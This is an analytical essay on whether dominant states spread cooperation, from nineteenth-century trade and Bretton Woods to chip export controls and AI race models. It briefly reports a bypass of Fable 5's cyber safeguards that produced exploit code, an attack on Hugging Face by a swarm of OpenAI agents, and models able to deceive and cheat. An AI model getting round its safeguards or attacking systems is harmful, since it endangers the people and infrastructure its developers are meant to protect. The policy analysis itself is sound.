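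This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The delay was about 25 years for the United States and longer for Britain, and the theory predicts neither figure. Krasner and Michael Webb conceded in *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989) that nobody had analysed these lags systematically. They also found that world trade was still growing faster than output in the 1980s. One defence of the theory was that the United States had remained dominant. Its share of the rich countries' combined output fell from 58% in 1953 to 40% in 1970, but then stayed at about 40% until 1986.

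### Whether Britain pushed others towards free trade

Even where dominance and open trade coincide, one may not have caused the other. *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe* (McKeown, 1983) found that Britain's behaviour was generally inconsistent with the theory. The history of British commercial policy that McKeown used contained one clear case of Britain linking tariffs to security. In 1836 Britain warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make Britain "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese safety, but Portugal raised them anyway. McKeown instead explained tariff changes by a political business cycle, in which governments find it easier to cut tariffs in good times and face more pressure to raise them in a slump.

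Britain did use force against weaker societies. Krasner notes that it intervened in Latin America and forced India into the international economy. He also thinks British military power helped secure the 1860 treaty with France, because Louis Napoleon cared more about good relations with Britain than about trade, but that is quite different from forcing France to sign. Stein, in *The hegemon's dilemma*, argues that major states lowered tariffs through bargains in which the dominant state made concessions and let others discriminate against its goods. On this view, a dominant state needs followers and has to make concessions to get them.

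Some scholars question whether Britain practised free trade at all. In *The Myth of Free-Trade Britain and Fortress France*, Nye found that average French tariffs were below British ones for most of the nineteenth century, even for some years after the Corn Laws ended. The economist Douglas Irwin replied that much of Britain's tariff income came from duties on goods such as tea and tobacco, which raised revenue without protecting British producers. If Irwin is right, Britain was still fairly open to foreign producers. The comparison also depends heavily on how tariffs are measured, because an average based on revenue can fall when a tariff is so high that nobody imports the product.

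### The gold standard and Bretton Woods

Eichengreen's 1987 paper is the most careful test of whether dominant states produced stable monetary systems. He separated three questions that others had treated as one: whether dominant states created monetary systems, whether they kept those systems working, and whether their dominance could last under them.

The international gold standard spread without British pressure. Britain officially adopted gold in 1821 and remained almost alone for half a century. Other countries followed in the 1870s, mainly because new mines made silver cheap and threatened inflation in countries that still used it. Britain's use of gold also made it more attractive, since countries that wanted to borrow in London benefited from a currency with a fixed value in pounds.

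Once the gold standard existed, the Bank of England could attract money from abroad by raising its interest rate. Other European central banks raised theirs to protect their own reserves, which left poorer countries short of funds because they were less able to attract them. Eichengreen therefore credits stability to the European financial centres collectively, and notes that only they enjoyed it. The Bank was also not a reliable lender of last resort, since in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 it was more likely to need a loan than to make one.

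The interwar years give the theory its best support. France and the United States competed for gold by raising interest rates, which drained reserves from other countries and pushed down prices worldwide. By the end of 1932 the two held nearly 63% of the gold in central banks. The Bank of England had to some extent set a common policy before 1914, but no central bank was strong enough to do so between the wars.

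The United States was far more dominant when it negotiated the Bretton Woods agreement in 1944, which fixed exchange rates and created the IMF. The British plan, by John Maynard Keynes, would have given countries $26 billion to draw on and exposed the United States to as much as $23 billion of the cost. The American plan proposed a $5 billion fund with a $2 billion American share. The final figures were $8.8 billion and $2.75 billion, much closer to the American proposal. But Britain, though heavily dependent on American money, won the right for countries to devalue when their economies were badly out of balance and to restrict movements of capital. The United States wanted an agreement and had few other partners to turn to while the war continued.

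The United States then did much of what Kindleberger thought a leader should do. It gave Europe $11.6 billion through the Marshall Plan between 1948 and 1952, and it bought European and Japanese goods even when those countries' governments subsidised them. By the 1960s it needed help to maintain the dollar's price in gold. When investors bet against that price after Britain devalued the pound in 1967, a group of countries sold $3 billion of gold to defend it, and the United States supplied $2.2 billion of that gold.

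The system also weakened the state that supported it. As trade grew, other countries needed more dollars as reserves, but each dollar they held was a claim on a limited stock of American gold. From 1965 those claims exceeded the stock, and in 1971 the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Eichengreen concluded that stability had always depended on cooperation, even when one economy was dominant.

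### Why a dominant state may not punish

Eichengreen also used a simple model to ask whether a dominant state would discipline others. Suppose a country that devalues takes 6 units of output from its rival because its exports become cheaper. Each devaluation also disrupts payments, causing a loss of 10 units that the two countries bear in proportion to their size.

If the two countries are equal, the first to devalue gains 6 and loses 5. Its rival is then 11 worse off, but can reduce that loss to 10 by devaluing too. This would leave the first country 10 worse off as well, so it will not devalue if it expects retaliation.

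Now suppose one country has 90% of world output. If the small country devalues, it gains 6 and loses only 1. The large country loses 15, but retaliating would raise its loss to 18, so it does nothing. It would do better to pay the small country to stay in the system, and any payment between 5 and 15 leaves both better off.

The model therefore supports the benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory over the coercive one. Eichengreen acknowledged limits to the model. Payments encourage other states to threaten to leave, and a state that expects many such disputes may retaliate at a loss to build a reputation. Small countries may also depend so much on trade that disruption would hurt them more than the model assumes.

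### Statistical tests

Scholars still disagreed about whether dominance affected trade when Mansfield published *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* in 1992. His statistical work, which he developed in a 1994 book, pointed to a U-shaped relationship, with trade higher when power was either very concentrated or widely spread, and lower in between. This partly supports Krasner, who also thought a world of many small, developed states could be fairly open. David Lake, who traced American trade policy from 1887 to 1939 in *Power, protection, and free trade* (1988), argued that two leading states could sustain cooperation between them. That could help explain why trade grew before 1914, when Britain and the United States were both strong.

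*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test, uses 76,849 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020 to compare each country's share of the world's new treaties with its power. Countries with more than 10% of world power, on an index that includes military, economic, technological and diplomatic strength, signed a share about 5 percentage points larger than otherwise expected. The difference was nearly 8 points when only Britain until the 1910s and the United States from the 1940s were counted as dominant. This is substantial, because even the most active countries sign only 10% to 25% of new treaties in a decade.

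The result shows that powerful states attract treaties, but it cannot show that dominance increases the total number of treaties, because one country's share can only grow if another's shrinks. The yearly totals also don't follow dominance closely. They rose to almost 200 just before the First World War, when Britain's lead had largely gone, and began a steep fall after 2001, when American power was still close to its peak.

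Broner and colleagues also found that a 1% increase in treaties between two countries was associated with about 0.26% more trade between them, or 0.1% after allowing for lasting differences between pairs of countries. Earlier treaties predicted later trade, but future treaties did not predict current trade, which is some evidence that treaties increase trade. The researchers warn that this does not prove cause and effect.

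### How much the historical record can prove

Two dominant states, or three if the Soviet Union counts within its own bloc, are too few to separate the effects of dominance from those of other conditions at the time, even with a database of over a million yearly trade records. For example, the United States opened trade after 1945 while it was also protecting allies against the Soviet Union. This gave the allies a strong reason to accept the American system and gave the United States a reason to tolerate their trade barriers.

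Researchers also disagree about which state is dominant. The power index that Broner and colleagues use still put the United States ahead of China in 2022. An older index, based on measures such as steel production, energy use and numbers of soldiers, had China ahead by the 1990s. Defenders of the theory can often choose a measure under which the leading state was dominant whenever trade was open.

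The theory also has benevolent and coercive versions, so the Marshall Plan and the forced opening of India both count as a dominant state supporting an open economy, but only the Marshall Plan suggests that other countries were better off. In Broner and colleagues' own model, coercion can spread common rules so widely that the world as a whole is worse off.

The evidence best supports the view that a dominant state can make cooperation easier when it wants cooperation, is far ahead of other states and is willing to make concessions. Dominance alone is not enough, as the United States showed in the 1920s, and cooperation can continue after dominance ends.

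### What carries over to AI safety

The United States leads in AI by enough to count as dominant in some respects. It has five to seven times China's AI compute, while Britain's share of world trade was never much more than twice its nearest rival's. Bretton Woods suggests that even a lead this large would not let Washington write AI rules alone, especially when it needs Taiwanese and European suppliers to keep it.

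Incentives to comply are much weaker for AI safety rules than for trade rules. A country that joins an open trading system can sell more abroad almost at once, and its exporters then lobby to keep the system. A developer that delays a model for safety testing loses revenue now, and the benefit is avoiding an accident. Some companies would gain from safety rules, such as those that sell testing services or already meet the standard, but they are a much smaller interest group than the exporters and banks that defended free trade.

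This difference is smaller for rules that also help companies sell their products. Broner and colleagues assume that shared regulations make trade cheaper, which gives countries a reason to adopt a large partner's rules without being threatened. Common formats for testing or incident reporting could spread this way, because a developer could satisfy several governments with one set of documents. A limit on the size of training runs does not make trade cheaper, so countries lack this reason to adopt it.

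Retaliation is also harder in AI safety than in trade. A state can answer a tariff with a tariff, but if it dropped its safety precautions because another country had, it would increase the danger to itself. It would have to penalise the other country in some unrelated way, for example by withholding chips. Britain's failed threat to Portugal is a reason to doubt that this always works, although a country short of computing power may be easier to pressure.

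Timing may be the most worrying difference between this history and AI. The United States became the strongest economy after the First World War but did not build an open trading system until the end of the Second, after a depression and six years of war had changed its politics. America's best AI models today are only months ahead of China's, so a similar delay could easily outlast that lead.

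## How market size and control of supply let one state set others' rules

A dominant state can win cooperation by making concessions, as the United States did after 1945, but it can also put those who refuse at a disadvantage. It can set the rules for a market that foreign companies depend on, or control something foreigners need, such as advanced chips, and supply it only on conditions. Either method is likely to cost less than a program like the Marshall Plan, and neither requires other governments to think the rule is good.

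### The pull of a large market

The political scientist Daniel Drezner set out the market argument in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). Suppose a manufacturer sells most of its products in one large foreign country, which then introduces a safety rule. Meeting the rule adds 2% to the manufacturer's costs, while running a separate production line for other markets would add 3%. The manufacturer therefore builds everything to the large country's standard. It also has a reason to ask its own government for the same rule, because its local competitors would bear the cost too.

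If a small country introduced that rule, some manufacturers would stop selling there. Drezner thought a state's power over regulation came from the size of its market and from how little it depended on other markets. He counted two great powers by that measure, the United States and the European Union. Most other countries followed when the two agreed on a rule, and rival standards competed when they disagreed.

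The argument applies only partly to AI, because developers can easily make a second version of a software product, such as one with a filter only for American users. Precautions taken before release are harder to limit to one market, since a company that has tested a model for one market has tested it for all of them. But the US government mostly asks for such testing rather than requiring it, so there are few American safety rules to spread. The EU has both binding safety rules and a large market.

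### Control of a chokepoint

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the second route in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks for payments, data and manufacturing tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut other states off from it.

Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, with strong American encouragement, the EU made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme three years later, but it was also under an oil embargo, so the disconnection cannot fully explain its decision.

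A state that controls a chokepoint can influence companies that don't sell in its market. A company that sells nothing in the United States can ignore American product rules, but it may still need chips that Nvidia designs. Chokepoints are therefore a more promising way than market size to influence Chinese developers.

### Which rules need pressure

Beth Simmons, in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), asked why some financial rules spread from the dominant financial centre without much effort while others needed threats. Her answer depended on whether other countries have an incentive to copy the rule and whether their failure to copy it harms the dominant state.

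Simmons wrote about finance, so the AI examples in this table extend her argument.

| | Failure to copy does the dominant state little harm | Failure to copy harms the dominant state |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | The rule spreads by itself. Finance: accounting standards. AI: common formats for test reports. | The rule spreads mainly through the market, with some help from shared institutions. Finance: bank capital. AI: protecting closed models from theft. |
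| **Others gain by not copying** | The rule hardly spreads. AI: reporting minor incidents with only local effects. | The dominant state has to apply pressure. Finance: money laundering. AI: testing for dangerous capabilities, safeguards on open-weight models, limits on training. |

Skipping the precautions required by the most important AI safety rules saves a developer time, while the harm can spread to any country. This resembles money laundering, where a bank attracts customers by not checking where their money comes from.

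Foreign pressure changed some countries' laws on money laundering. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries had set up, published a list of 15 uncooperative jurisdictions and urged banks to treat business with them as suspicious. It added others later, but by late 2006 the list was empty because the listed governments had passed the laws the task force wanted. How much laundering this stopped is less clear. Governments facing similar pressure over AI might pass a law requiring AI testing and then enforce it weakly.

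### The Basel accord

Banks fund their lending partly with their owners' money, or capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 Basel accord set a common minimum for capital of 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with $100 million of business loans needed at least $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half weight, so a bank with $100 million of them needed only $4 million.

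The Basel accord came out of the Latin American debt crisis. American banks had lent heavily to countries that stopped paying in 1982, and Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese competitors held less and could therefore lend more cheaply. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard, which they could apply to foreign banks operating in New York and London. No large international bank could give up its business in both cities. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries within the year, and the twelve countries on the Basel Committee approved the accord in July 1988.

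Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the Basel accord served the interests of American politicians. In their view, these politicians needed to satisfy voters who were angry about helping the banks, without cutting the banks' profits. Imposing the same regulatory costs on Japanese banks let them do both. Japan would have preferred no agreement, but the threat to its banks' market access removed that option. Oatley and Nabors thus rejected the usual account, in which the accord solved a shared problem because every country wanted safer banks but none wanted to act first.

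Their account explains the threat better than the shared-problem account does. But if the aim was to help American banks at Japan's expense, it is doubtful that the accord succeeded. John Wagster found in 1996 that the shareholders of Japanese banks gained about 32% over the events leading to the accord, while those of the other countries' banks he studied had no significant gain. One reason may be that Japan won a valuable concession, the right to count 45% of the unrealised profits on a bank's shareholdings as capital. (The concession looked much less valuable after the Tokyo stock market crashed in 1990.)

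The accord also seems to have done some good. Average capital at large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted the standard. But banks learned to get round it. Nearly all business loans had the same risk weight, so a bank could lend to riskier companies at higher interest without raising more capital. A limit on AI training based only on the amount of computation would encourage similar workarounds.

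### Rating foreign aviation regulators

In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing whether countries whose airlines flew to the United States supervised those airlines properly. The FAA rates the foreign regulator, not the airline, against standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for air travel. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can usually keep their flights to the United States but cannot add any, and US airlines cannot sell seats on the foreign airlines' planes under a shared flight number.

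The restriction costs the airlines money, which gives them a reason to press their own government for better supervision. India's cabinet approved 75 more inspectors to try to keep the country's top rating, but India lost it days later, in January 2014, and regained it in April 2015. Mexico took more than two years to regain its rating and Thailand more than nine, so even a country that depends on tourists may be slow to respond.

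The effect on crashes is harder to measure, and there seems to be no good estimate of how many the programme prevented. Fatal accidents are so rare in most countries that comparing the years before and after a downgrade reveals very little, and flying became safer almost everywhere over the same decades. The best evidence of the programme's effect is that regulators hired inspectors and rewrote rules to recover their ratings. The programme also encouraged ICAO to audit countries itself, at first only those that volunteered and from 1999 all of its members.

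It helped that the United States was enforcing standards that other governments had already accepted. The penalty was also limited, and a country knew how to end it. AI has no equivalent of the ICAO standards yet, although those Britain plans to propose to the G20 could be a start.

### How the chip coalition formed

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It needed other countries' help to restrict the equipment, because ASML, a Dutch company, leads the world in lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron compete directly with American suppliers. If the Dutch and Japanese companies had kept selling freely, the controls would have hurt China much less while still losing American companies customers. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*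 (2025) concludes that the strategy depends on allies' ability to impose their own controls, because the existing international export-control groups are too slow and inflexible.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands extended its controls to some of ASML's second-most-advanced machines. It had kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019, after American lobbying. The United States could threaten to restrict ASML's sales itself, because the machines contain American parts and it claims legal authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands also had their own security worries about China, so it is hard to tell how much of their cooperation the threat explains.

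From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) kept lists of goods that its members agreed not to sell to the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. It had no treaty, and each member had a veto. In 1951 the United States passed a law threatening to end aid to countries that sold banned goods, but it rarely carried out the threat. In 1954 it accepted a much shorter list because its European allies wanted to trade with the bloc.

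CoCom members resisted when the United States acted alone. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and other allies told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months. The allies shared his view of the Soviet Union as a threat but wanted to decide for themselves what to sell.

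Something similar is happening over chip equipment. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed up in June to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that the Dutch were lobbying Washington against a bill called the MATCH Act. The bill would make allies tighten their controls on China or face American restrictions on their equipment. In November the Dutch government called its reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The minister is now working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that if the bill passes, he will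 ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

The Dutch have more to lose than most CoCom members did, because over a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China. They also have more bargaining power, since the United States cannot buy ASML's best machines from anyone else.

### Selling chips in return for safety standards

So far the coalition has used its position to keep chips from China. It could instead sell them to any country that regulates frontier AI properly, and two proposals explain how this might work.

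Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in 2025. Each country would first pass its own rules for frontier AI, such as risk assessments and approval before large training runs. An international agency would then judge whether those rules were good enough, and countries it did not certify could not import advanced chips. The proposal is modeled on nuclear supply controls, under which countries accept inspections in return for civilian technology.

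In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar, proposed a club of countries led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate their export controls so that outsiders could not undercut the first two commitments. Sharing the benefits makes the plan more attractive to poorer countries, which might otherwise see little in it except new restrictions.

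Both plans rely on countries' continuing need for new chips. A country that breaks its promises could keep the chips it already has, but AI chips become outdated quickly, and it would soon want the next generation. An inspector can also count chips in a data centre more easily than copies of a program. It is harder to know what the chips are computing, so the agency would need access to company records or monitoring technology that users could not disable.

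China is the bigger difficulty, because an agreement it can never qualify for gives it no reason to adopt safety rules, while one it can qualify for requires the United States to sell its main rival the chips it most wants to withhold. Even if China tested its models carefully, it could use the same chips to run military software. Supporters could answer that a smaller club would still be useful because it would cover Gulf states and others building large data centres. That seems right, but such a club would leave out most of the strongest foreign developers.

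The United States might also struggle to qualify under Belfield's agreement, since it relies on voluntary testing. As the largest supplier, it would have to let outsiders judge its own rules before it could ask others to do the same.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to finished AI models rather than chips. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this the first time the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

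Ten days before the restriction, President Trump signed an order setting up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026), published by ABC News, reported that participation was voluntary. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

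On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, who were still allowed to use them under the order.

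The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon possible and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow bypass, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code.

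The legal basis was also uncertain. The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it immediately needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from any country. A user who sends a question to a model doesn't receive the model, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

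The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reported that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

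Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security.

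The episode is good evidence that the US government can make an American developer act quickly. Anthropic had reportedly refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but it obeyed the order within hours. It is less certain that the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown took no dangerous ability away from attackers, because they could get the same help from other models. The order also distinguished between users by nationality, which has little to do with whether somebody will misuse a model.

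It did even less to spread safety rules abroad. Foreign users lost access, but no foreign developer had to test anything, and no foreign government could restore the service by adopting a better law. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is right about models that anyone can download, but too strong for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off faster than customs officers can find a smuggled chip.

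### Why a threat can lose its force

Suppose access to American chips or models is worth 100 to a country, the best substitute is worth 40, and complying with American safety rules costs 50. The country will comply, because complying leaves it with 50 and refusing leaves it with 40.

If the country has a better substitute, worth 60, it does better by refusing. Substitutes for American chips are still poor, while Chinese models match American ones within months. The United States therefore has more leverage over countries that need chips than over those that only need a good model. That would change if China succeeded in becoming self-reliant in chips.

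Doubts about the supplier can have the same effect as a better substitute. If the country with a substitute worth 40 thinks there is a 20% chance of losing access even if it obeys the rules, compliance is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 50, or 38, which is less than the 40 it gets by refusing. With these illustrative numbers, any chance above one in six makes refusing the better choice. The Fable 5 order could raise this estimate, because users abroad lost access without breaking any rule. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to have its own AI.

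But states that resent a chokepoint do not always succeed in building an alternative. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and SWIFT again cut off Iranian banks, European governments created their own payment channel, INSTEX. It completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Building a rival to Nvidia or TSMC would be far harder than building a payment channel, so American control of chips could survive considerable misuse.

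A threat to cut off access also gives other countries no reason to improve their safety rules if access doesn't depend on those rules. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced new limits on renting advanced chips remotely. Its two stated aims were to protect national security and to promote the global adoption of American technology (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, among other places, and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers in those five countries are exempt if they have an American parent company.

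The exemption may be reasonable if American companies are less likely to pass chips on to China, but it also helps them compete with local data centres. A Malaysian company cannot earn the exemption by testing its models more carefully. The controls may still reduce risk by slowing Chinese developers, but they do not reward them for being careful, because they slow careful and careless ones equally.

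## Whether a technological lead gives time for safety

Chip controls that slow careful and careless Chinese developers alike could still make AI safer indirectly. They lengthen the American lead, and American companies could use the extra months to test their systems and fix problems before a rival catches up. People who hold this view think a country well ahead can slow down without being overtaken, while a close race pushes everyone to cut corners on safety.

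### The case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argued that a technological lead would give time for safety. The company expected transformative AI to arrive by 2028 and thought the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by then. It argued that if Chinese laboratories were level or only a few months behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore asked Washington to close the gaps in its chip controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad.

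A lead is also more valuable if the follower is less careful. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cited a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic would profit from most of the policies it proposed. Its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and could learn less from its models, and foreign customers would have fewer alternatives. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). These interests are a reason to test the company's argument against work by people with less at stake, though they don't make it wrong.

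The May paper has little to do with slowing down. In its favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is still growing, which would be unlikely if companies were slowing down. Anthropic wanted the lead mainly to give democracies time to write the rules. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called on developers to slow down. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on speed across companies in democratic countries, and coordination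 with authoritarian governments.

In November Amodei asked for legislation that would include speed limits. He still rejected a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also concedes that although a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, being ahead accelerates the whole field.

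In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to the September essay, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that binds every company could indeed help the leading one stay ahead.

The size of a lead limits how long a country can delay without falling behind. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep their pace, American companies can reach each new level of capability up to seven months later than planned and still be first. They could stop for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen, and either way they would get seven extra months. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a lead of a year or two. Anthropic asked for a lead that long in May, but the United States had only six to eight months in early 2026.

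The extra time from a lead helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks they can, because current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, which lets researchers study those problems directly in a way they could not in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei claims AI will turn out well if everyone does their job but doesn't argue for it.

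### How the size of a lead affects precautions

The best-known model of the pressure to cut safety in an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

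Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity toward each other. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It then has two options:

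- If it overtakes, its AI is safe with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what it can expect to gain.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e).

Overtaking is better for the follower whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to this level without inviting a challenge:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1

At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 cuts the risk to 20%. Halving enmity to 0.5 improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so a lead of 0.3 then allows a safety level of 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

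The model measures a lead by how much safety work the leader could do without falling behind. A lead of 1 means the leader could take every precaution and still tie with a follower that took none. Suppose full precautions would add two years to a project. The present American lead of seven months would then be about 0.3, and at enmity 1 the risk would be about 70%. A 12-month lead would reduce the risk to 50%, and a 24-month lead would remove it. If full precautions would add only six months, the present lead would already be enough. Nobody knows how much time they would add, so the model supports the idea that a longer lead helps but cannot show that 12 to 24 months is the right target.

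It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a careless follower is a few months behind, safety again depends mostly on whoever is least careful, so the leader's caution is not enough.

### More teams and more information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader's margin over the second-placed team tends to shrink. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, the average gap between the top two is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. For that range, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster at enmity 1:

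| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the risk because teams can then see when a race is close. If a team knows that a rival is just behind, cutting its precautions a little may decide the race, whereas the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability.

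There are exceptions. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

Developers can use public benchmarks to see how close their rivals are, which could make them hurry. But an agreement to slow AI development needs evaluators who can see what each company is doing, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

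### When followers gamble

A longer lead may also change how the follower behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, a more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win the competition but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it takes the gamble, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly too far behind can win only by cutting a corner.

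A longer lead doesn't always reduce the risk. If China fell from seven months behind to fourteen, it might give up on being first or decide that its only chance was to skip precautions. The policies that would lengthen the lead deny China chips, which could also increase enmity. In this model, more enmity often raises the risk of disaster and never reduces it.

The model also implies that a leader would not always reduce risk by sharing safety techniques. In one example with low enmity, both states use their most powerful version whenever each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. An improvement that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because it would encourage both states to deploy. Large enough improvements do reduce the overall risk.

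*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the winner received a large prize. Each Unsafe choice made a winning player more likely to lose everything, up to a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

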